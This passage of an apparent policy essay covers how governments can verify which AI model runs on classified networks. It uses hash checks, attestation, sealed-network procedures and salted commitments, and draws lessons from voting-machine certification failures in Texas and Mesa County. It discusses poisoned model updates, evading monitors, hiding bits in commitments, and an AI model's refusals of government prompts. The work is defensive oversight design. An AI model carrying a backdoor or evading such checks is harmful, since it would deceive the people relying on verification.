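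Before that, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, according to Anthropic's March complaint against the government. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September. He said that users of Maven, a military system from Palantir, had tried "newer versions" of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok.

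New suppliers say the Pentagon now gets them onto secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. A six-week audit would take half that time. NVIDIA and Reflection are to supply open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. But Reflection hadn't yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

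### Who can change the models, and what developers can see

Once Anthropic hands over a model, the company can no longer see or alter it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats this as undisputed, though the technical details come from an Anthropic executive's declaration. The department uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and the limits on use exist only in the contract. Anthropic can't read the prompts or shut the models down. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

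The department can update Claude Gov only by replacing the whole model. Cloud providers and the department test each new model first, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. A hash check suits this arrangement because the weights stay the same between replacements.

OpenAI claims to have much more control. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it deploys only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety software, and involves security-cleared staff. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, which include bans on mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It doesn't say what its staff can see on the classified network or what happens after an alarm. Each update to its filters also makes the deployed system differ from the audited one, so an auditor would need the hash of every update.

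Less is known about Google. According to Republic World, a source told Reuters in the spring that the company had signed a deal for classified work. The news site The Intercept sued for the companies' contracts and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Of the contracts for classified networks, only OpenAI's was included, and The Intercept was still waiting for the others in September, according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

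The department also wants to maintain, repair and upgrade the AI systems it buys itself, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the department's strategy for obtaining the rights to do so.

Neither the department's May announcement nor OpenAI's statement mentions a hash, an attestation report or any other check that the running model is the tested one. The department may do such checks, but the public can't tell. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says military AI in general is subject to minimal transparency.

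### Disputes over terms and versions

The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The California court ruled against one designation in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

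Both cases raised the question of who can tamper with a deployed model. The department first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had replied that it had no "kill switch", and the government later dropped the claim. It then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. The California district court found no basis for suspecting this, and said the government hadn't explained in the record why testing each model wouldn't be enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit was satisfied that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

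A hash check would help the department detect tampering after the test, but not a model that was already poisoned.

One of the government's examples was that Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The California district court found that the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also relied on refusals at one agency, apparently in the same episode.

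Even the text of OpenAI's contract is in dispute. One of the documents The Intercept received includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The dispute matters to an auditor because findings about the refusals of OpenAI's public models may not apply to a version built to refuse less. OpenAI and the government accepted the contract by signing a separate page on February 6. If that page had included the contract's hash, a court with the unredacted text could have quickly checked whether it was the signed version.

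### A procedure for a sealed network

The ministry's investigators could use the following procedure, adapted from the methods used on connected networks. This design has not been tested in the field.

1. **Import.** The files enter through a one-way link, an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. At one gigabit a second, 400 GB takes about 53 minutes. An inspector brings the auditor's signed hash separately, on paper if necessary, and compares it with the hash of the files that arrived.
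2. **Certificates.** The same link brings in the chip makers' certificates, their lists of revoked chips and NVIDIA's lists of correct firmware hashes. Each list has a number and an expiry date.
3. **Attestation.** The servers send their reports to a verifier's machine inside the network. It stands in a locked room, and nobody who answers to the minister can enter the room or log in.
4. **Log.** The verifier's machine records each approved manifest and each attestation result in an internal transparency log. Two other bodies with security clearance run witnesses.
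5. **Reruns.** The investigators' requests pass through a gateway that the verifier controls, which supplies the seeds and logs the answers. Auditors with clearance rerun a random sample on their own machine inside the network.

Reruns are the safeguard if the ministry forges attestation reports from servers in its own building.

The expiry dates limit how long the verifier can accept a revoked chip. If the lists expire after 30 days and AMD revokes a chip the day after an import, the verifier could accept that chip for another 29 days. With a one-way link, new lists can arrive daily and expire after a week. Lists that couriers carry on disks may need the full month. The verifier also needs its own clock, because an administrator able to set the clock back could keep an old list valid forever. The list numbers stop the ministry from supplying last year's list again.

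An AMD chip's signing key changes with its firmware, so before a firmware update, someone outside the network has to request a new certificate for each chip. AMD can see from those requests which chips the ministry is updating. If that reveals too much, the ministry could request certificates for a larger group of chips, including some it doesn't use on this network.

If a list expires or a check fails, the verifier must either stop the model or raise an alarm. Fraud investigators can work without AI for a day, but a sudden stop during a military operation could lead to deaths. The department raised this concern about Claude's refusals, and the D.C. Circuit considered it reasonable, according to Steptoe. The military would probably accept only an alarm, with a deadline for someone to investigate it.

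The alarm also has to get out of a network that lets data in but not out. Each month, the verifier could carry out of the facility a short form with the number of checks, failures and expired lists, in a format that security officers have approved in advance. If the form doesn't appear on time, outsiders know something is wrong.

Classified work is also divided into compartments, and an auditor cleared for one may not see another. If the sample left out a compartment, the ministry could run its unaudited model there. The reruns could instead be done on a sealed machine that reports only a match or a mismatch, so nobody has to read the text unless there is a mismatch.

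AI companies may have to solve some of these problems for their own sites. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could feasibly adopt isolated networks within one to two years. In October it reported building prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though these did not focus on physical security. It now plans to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

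### A commitment that a court can open later

The public can't read the internal log, but the ministry can publish a salted commitment to it. On March 1 it would do the following:

1. The ministry and the inspector list every version approved for the classified network. The hash of the list is M.
2. A machine draws a random 256-bit salt, s, and computes C = hash(s, M).
3. A security officer recomputes C and allows its 64 characters to leave the network.
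4. The ministry prints C in the official gazette.
5. The inspector puts copies of s and the list in two safes, one of them at a court.

C reveals nothing about the model. Even a foreign intelligence service that guesses the list can't confirm its guess without the salt. The ministry publishes a new C with a new salt every month, even if the list hasn't changed, so outsiders can't tell when it switches models.

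Two years later, a man sues because investigators stopped his benefits after reading a summary by the model. The court appoints an expert with security clearance, who opens the safe and recomputes hash(s, M). If the result matches C, the value in the gazette, the list is the one from March 1 and not a more flattering one the ministry substituted later. The expert then hashes the archived weights, compares them with the manifest on the list, and reruns the man's case with the logged seed.

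The commitment proves only which model the ministry declared. The expert needs the log and the rerun to learn which model the ministry ran, so the law has to require the ministry to keep the weights and the logged texts. Any missing weights or texts should again count as a failed check.

A leaked salt would let someone test guesses about the list, but it wouldn't reveal the list itself. Security officers may also worry that an insider could hide a message in C. An insider who tried a million salts could choose about 20 of C's 256 bits, enough for two or three letters.

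### Secret tests on a secret model

An auditor may want to ask the investigators' model classified questions, such as how the ministry selects people for surveillance. The developer shouldn't see the questions, and the auditor may not be allowed to see the weights. According to the summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy software, discussed ways to conduct such audits, including with classified test data.

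The Attestable Audits system, which keeps both the model and the tests secret, could be used to check models on a classified network. Two of its features suit that setting. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each user session starts with blank memory and no permanent storage, so one user's text isn't left behind for the next. The system also releases only a single combined result, such as "refused 497 of 500", which a security officer can review quickly.

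The test program could still be written to leak part of the weights through its result. If the system allows only a whole number from 0 to 500 as the result, each run can reveal at most nine bits. The system would also need local copies of the transparency log and the hardware maker's certificates, and neither the ministry nor the developer should house the machine. The prototype was tested on a small model in a commercial cloud, so its results don't show how well this would work for a 400 GB model on a sealed network.

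Anthropic worked with the US Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a top secret environment, according to a company court filing quoted by longform.social. The quoted passage doesn't describe the method or the results.

### Who could do the verifying

An inspector general, whose office audits a government department from within, is the obvious candidate to run the verifier's machine. In the US, inspectors general have broad access to their department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. But the defense secretary can legally block an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told. The president can also remove an inspector general.

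A legislative committee can question ministers and withhold money, but it usually depends on what the government tells it. One of the laws used against Anthropic requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The California district court found that Secretary Pete Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any such measures, and Congress didn't ask for more. A committee would do better if it received the verifier's monthly form, which has the same questions every time, and had at least one staff member cleared to enter the room.

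A court can order the ministry to open a commitment, and its rulings bind the government. But a court can act only after somebody sues, and a citizen who never learns that a classified model was involved has no reason to sue. Governments can also ask judges to exclude secret evidence from a case. Steptoe writes that the D.C. Circuit resolved unclear points of law in the government's favor because national security was at stake.

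A second agency, such as a national cybersecurity office, may already have engineers with clearance and suitable GPUs. But it answers to the same head of government as the department, and that person can move the task elsewhere. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk from Anthropic. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating the contract with the company. He said his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganization, but the California district court held that this broke the rules.

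For the ministry, the law could divide the work among four bodies. The inspector general would run the verifier's machine, engineers from the second agency would do the reruns, the committee would receive the monthly form, and a court would keep the salts. The law should name each body and treat a check by any other as invalid, so that the minister can't give the work to a more compliant office.

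## What voting-machine certification shows about hash checks

The ministry's four verifying bodies exist only on paper, but election officials in the United States already do a similar job. When a company delivers a voting machine, they have to check whether it runs the software that an independent laboratory tested. The federal program took full effect in January 2007, according to *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), a list kept by the agency in charge, the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC). Officials have therefore had time to learn what can go wrong when ordinary people carry out a hash check.

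### From the laboratory to the county

The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* describes a procedure much like the one for an AI model's manifest:

1. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the system against the federal guidelines. The EAC has to approve the test plan and the report.
2. The manufacturer and the laboratory make a trusted build, which means compiling the tested source code under controlled conditions.
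3. The laboratory deposits the source code, the finished programs and the hashes of both in an EAC repository. It adds the build instructions and a copy of the computer that did the build, so that somebody can restore the system many years later.
4. The manufacturer supplies a tool for comparing a delivered machine with the certified version. For ordinary computers this is typically a disk that starts the machine by itself, so the installed software doesn't take part in its own examination. The laboratory tests the tool.
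5. The manufacturer and the laboratory sign a letter, under penalty of law, confirming the build, the deposit and the tool.
6. The EAC issues a certificate for the listed configurations. Any change that it hasn't authorized voids the certificate.
7. State and local officials use the tool to check the machines they receive.

An earlier edition of the manual, quoted in the EAC's *ExpressVote 1.0 Trusted Build* (2020), required the laboratory to get every off-the-shelf component from an outside source. This made it harder for a manufacturer to substitute an altered one.

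Laboratories need approval from two agencies. The standards agency NIST assesses their technical competence, and the EAC then reviews factors such as conflicts of interest and financial stability. The second assessment matters because the manufacturer hires the laboratory. In March 2026 the EAC removed a clause that had allowed waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules (EAC, *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1*, 2026).

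### The current guidelines

The EAC adopted the current guidelines, version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), on February 10, 2021. States don't have to follow them unless state law requires it, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). The first system certified to them was Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025, almost four and a half years after they were adopted. Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 followed in November.

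In early 2026 the EAC's list contained 88 certified systems, 86 of which had met only standards from 2005 or 2002. The EAC (2026) certified an updated Vanguard in June. By late November, manufacturers had submitted seven more systems under version 2.0, and three of those had approved test plans, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026). Vanguard's manufacturer says in *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®* that five counties and a city in Virginia were due to use the system for the first time in November. Version 2.1 of the guidelines is under review, according to the *VVSG FAQ* of Election Systems & Software (ES&S), a large manufacturer.

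An AI model could be obsolete before such a process finished. But the long life of voting systems helps anyone studying hash checks, because examiners have been able to watch the same company's procedure over several years.

### What the Texas examiner found

Texas has its own examiners review voting systems after the EAC has certified them. One of them, Brian Mechler, examined ES&S's EVS 6.1.0.0 in January 2020. The system includes election management software, which officials use to design ballots and add up results. ES&S's instructions told the county to record "golden" hashes right after installing this software and to compare later hashes with them. Mechler pointed out in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.0.0* (2020) that this shows only that the software hasn't changed since installation. A wrong version installed on the first day would have passed every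 later check.

The check also produced a list of changed files, and officials were supposed to confirm that each was a harmless log or data file. At the examination, the list had over 6,000 entries because the laptop had been through three other certification events. County employees will not read a list that long carefully in the week before an election.

In August 2020 Mechler examined the next version, which had a better-designed check for scanners and voting devices. An official copied the device's software onto one USB drive and put the checking scripts and the certified hashes on another. A separate computer, started from a DVD, then compared the hashes of the copied software with the certified ones.

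Mechler forgot to put the file of certified hashes on the second drive. The script reported that the software matched.

The cause was a small programming mistake, which Mechler explains in *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (2020). The script used the standard program `diff`, which lists the differences between two files. If one file is missing, `diff` sends an error message through a separate channel. The script ignored that channel and checked only the list of differences, which was empty. It should have checked the number `diff` returns when it finishes, which is 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if there was an error. The scripts for the company's other scanners and voting devices had the same bug. The EAC had certified the system, and the EAC's manual now requires laboratories to test such tools.

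ES&S staff had also been running the check for their customers. Mechler called this "at best, a conflict of interest", since the check is how a county finds out whether the company delivered the right software. Texas had told its counties in 2019 to verify hashes when they received equipment. Mechler wanted them to do it themselves, with a second person watching, before and after every election. He still recommended certifying the system, but said he wouldn't recommend another ES&S release unless the company substantially improved the check.

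### A real mismatch

That September, Texas officials examining another ES&S system found a real hash mismatch on the ExpressVote 1.0, a touchscreen device that prints a voter's choices on paper. The company's representative said the mismatch was expected and also occurred in the previous version, EVS 6.0.2.0. Forty-three Texas counties were using that version, and 18 of them had the affected device, with 720 machines in all.

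The cause was an old start-up image with a copyright date. ES&S staff had updated the machines from a USB drive, which replaced the main software but not the image. According to the EAC, no accredited laboratory had tested this installation method. The representative claimed that the laboratory had approved it, but both laboratories involved denied this.

The hash check exposed one outdated picture and, through it, an unapproved installation method that a mock election would probably never have revealed. But it couldn't show whether the difference was harmless, so Texas had to hire a laboratory to compare the two versions and confirm that only the picture differed. The check also worked only because somebody carried it out by hand. The machine displayed no warning, and the EAC had certified EVS 6.0.2.0 in October 2018, so some machines may have had the wrong picture for almost two years.

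Texas demanded a clean installation on all 720 machines. The EAC had many more counties to deal with, about a month before a presidential election, so it proposed a quicker process in which the laboratories would examine the affected versions and the EAC would accept the picture as a minor change. That was sensible for a copyright date. But an authority under time pressure may also approve software that is already running instead of restoring the version it certified, and an operator with worse intentions than ES&S could take advantage of that.

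In *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.2.0.0* (2022), Mechler reported that most of the faults had been repaired. The scripts now warned when a file was missing, and the check of the election management system used hashes from the laboratory. However, the scripts for that system ran on the computer they were checking, so anyone who had tampered with the computer could have tampered with the result too. Mechler asked ES&S to move the check to a separate machine or explain why it couldn't.

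Even Vanguard, the first system certified to the new guidelines, needed a correction to the instructions for its manual hash check. In November 2025, four months after certifying the system, the EAC approved new instructions that make the output easier to compare with the hashes in the federal repository, according to the EAC's *HRT-01720* (2025).

### Mesa County

In Colorado, a "trusted build" also means the visit at which a county's voting equipment gets new software. Mesa County had one on May 25, 2021. According to an August 2021 order by the Colorado Secretary of State, county clerk Tina Peters and two other people entered the equipment area outside working hours on the Sunday before the build. Investigators believe that someone copied a server's hard drive that day. A second copy dates from after the build, and both appeared online in August.

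The Colorado Secretary of State found that one of Peters' companions also attended the build without authorization. Passwords for the machines' BIOS, the basic software that starts a computer, later appeared on social media, and the state thinks someone probably collected them during the visit. A state order quoted by The Colorado Sun cites evidence that the clerk's office had told staff to turn off the cameras before the build. The cameras stayed off until August.

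A hash check could hardly have exposed any of this, because copying a disk or photographing a password leaves the files on the disk unchanged. The investigation began with the passwords that had become public.

On August 12 the state barred the county from using 41 components. Colorado Politics' *Citing security breach, Griswold orders Mesa County to replace voting equipment* (2021) quotes Secretary of State Jena Griswold as saying that their integrity "cannot be established". Hashing the voting software again wouldn't have established it. During the months without cameras, someone with the BIOS passwords could have altered settings or firmware that the hash check doesn't read. The state's orders contain no evidence that anyone did, and state officials said the leak had affected no election results. The county still had to replace the equipment because nobody could prove it was sound.

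An unexplained gap in the server-room video would create the same problem for the ministry's servers. The ombudsman should then insist on new machines, because a matching hash is little assurance about hardware that somebody may have opened.

### Software independence

Election officials can check a result without trusting the software. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST defined the property that makes this possible, calling a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The software may still be faulty or malicious, but a wrong outcome has to leave evidence that the software can't erase. If that evidence also lets officials correct the outcome without a new election, Rivest and Wack call the system strongly software-independent. VVSG 2.0 requires software independence.

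The usual evidence that votes were counted correctly is a paper ballot that the voter has marked or at least read. In November 2019 the ExpressVote XL, a large touchscreen machine that can also count votes, produced wrong totals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, because of a problem with the ballot's layout. Officials scanned the same paper on another ES&S model, the DS200, and got the correct totals. Mechler noted in February 2020 that ES&S hadn't yet fixed the bug in any certified release, so a machine running certified software could have passed a hash check and still miscounted.

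Paper ballots give weaker protection when a touchscreen machine prints them. A voter who doesn't read the printout may hand in a ballot with choices they didn't make, and no later count can recover the right ones.

### Why 63 ballots can be enough

Counting all the paper ballots by hand is slow, so a risk-limiting audit examines a random sample and continues to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

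In a ballot-comparison audit, officials first fix the machine's record of every ballot. They then draw ballots at random, read each one and compare it with the machine's record of that same ballot. (EVS 6.2.0.0 has an option to print an ID on each ballot for this purpose.)

Let m be the margin, the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots. In a two-candidate race where m is 10%, the required sample follows from these steps:

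1. If the reported winner really lost or tied, the machine's errors must have created the entire lead.
2. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to the lead, by taking a vote from the loser and giving it to the winner.
3. At least m/2 of the ballots, or 5%, must therefore be wrong in the winner's favor.
4. The chance that n randomly drawn ballots include none of these is at most (1 − m/2)^n, or 0.95^n.
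5. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59.

The standard formula asks for slightly more:

n = −2γ × ln(risk limit) / m

Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark used it in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012), with γ = 1.03905. For a 5% risk limit and a 10% margin it gives

2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.1 = 62.3,

so officials examine 63 ballots. The factor γ pays for some tolerance. Without it, a single ballot that the machine had switched from the loser to the winner would force a full hand count. With it, such a ballot raises the sample to 131, if no other errors turn up. A smaller error, such as a blank ballot counted for the winner, raises it to 76.

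The number of ballots cast isn't in the formula, so 63 are enough for a large county or a whole state. A closer race needs a larger sample, which reaches 623 at a 1% margin.

The audit works regardless of what software the machines were running. Officials could skip every hash check and still detect a wrong outcome with the promised probability, provided that the paper ballots are complete and nobody has tampered with them. Officials therefore have to guard the ballots instead of proving what happened inside the machines.

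### What the ministry can copy

The Texas findings apply to an AI model almost unchanged. Ministry staff who check their own servers are in the same position as ES&S staff who check their own deliveries. If the ministry records hashes after installing the model and compares later checks with those, it has made its own golden set. The reference hashes have to come from the auditor's entry in the public log instead. The administrator of the ministry's server can also make a script that runs on it report any result.

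Before relying on any check, the verifier should also run it once with an altered file and once with a missing file to confirm that it reports each problem. These tests take a few minutes, and the missing-file test would have exposed ES&S's bug years earlier.

The paper ballot is much harder to reproduce for an AI model. A ballot records the voter's choice before any software counts it, and the sum of the ballots is by definition the correct result. A citizen's letter records only what the citizen asked for, and nothing else in the ministry's files independently shows what the right answer was.

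Logged letters and reruns on a trusted machine can replace part of what paper does. If the ministry substitutes another model, rerunning an affected answer should expose it, even if every hash and attestation report is forged. To that extent the answers satisfy Rivest and Wack's definition with respect to the ministry's servers, but not with respect to the audited model, because the rerun uses that model too. The rerun is like counting the Northampton ballots again on a second ExpressVote XL with the same software, which would reveal tampering with the first machine but repeat the layout error. The DS200 could correct that error because it read the voters' choices from the paper. If the verifier reran a letter on a different AI model and the two disagreed, the verifier would have no such record to show which was right.

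The small sample used in election audits doesn't carry over to checking a model's answers either. Suppose the verifier reruns 63 of the day's million answers and all of them match. It can then be 95% confident that the ministry substituted fewer than 4.6% of the answers. In an election with a 10% margin, an error rate that low can't change the winner, so the audit can stop. But the ministry could still have substituted up to about 46,000 answers. Each benefit decision is a separate outcome, so correct decisions in other cases don't make up for a wrong one.

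A citizen who appeals can ask the ministry to rerun her own case. This gives the ministry one advantage over an election office, because ballot secrecy prevents a voter from asking how the machine counted her ballot.

People can create the missing record for some answers. Experienced officials could use the original documents to decide a random sample of claims before seeing the model's draft, then deposit their decisions with the ombudsman. Comparing those decisions with the model's answers would reveal errors in the audited version as well as substitutions. Because officials sometimes disagree, the auditor should have two of them decide each sampled claim and measure how often they differ. If the officials disagree with each other on 8% of claims, a model that disagrees with them on 8% isn't obviously worse than they are.

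How well this works depends on the question. The law usually fixes the amount of a housing benefit, so a careful official's calculation is nearly as good a check as a ballot. A letter explaining a rejection has many acceptable versions, and two readers may judge it differently. The model's refusal to sort citizens by their political views is the easiest to check, because everyone knows the right answer in advance. If the log shows such a request and a list of names in reply, the ombudsman can tell that the reply was wrong without knowing which model wrote it.
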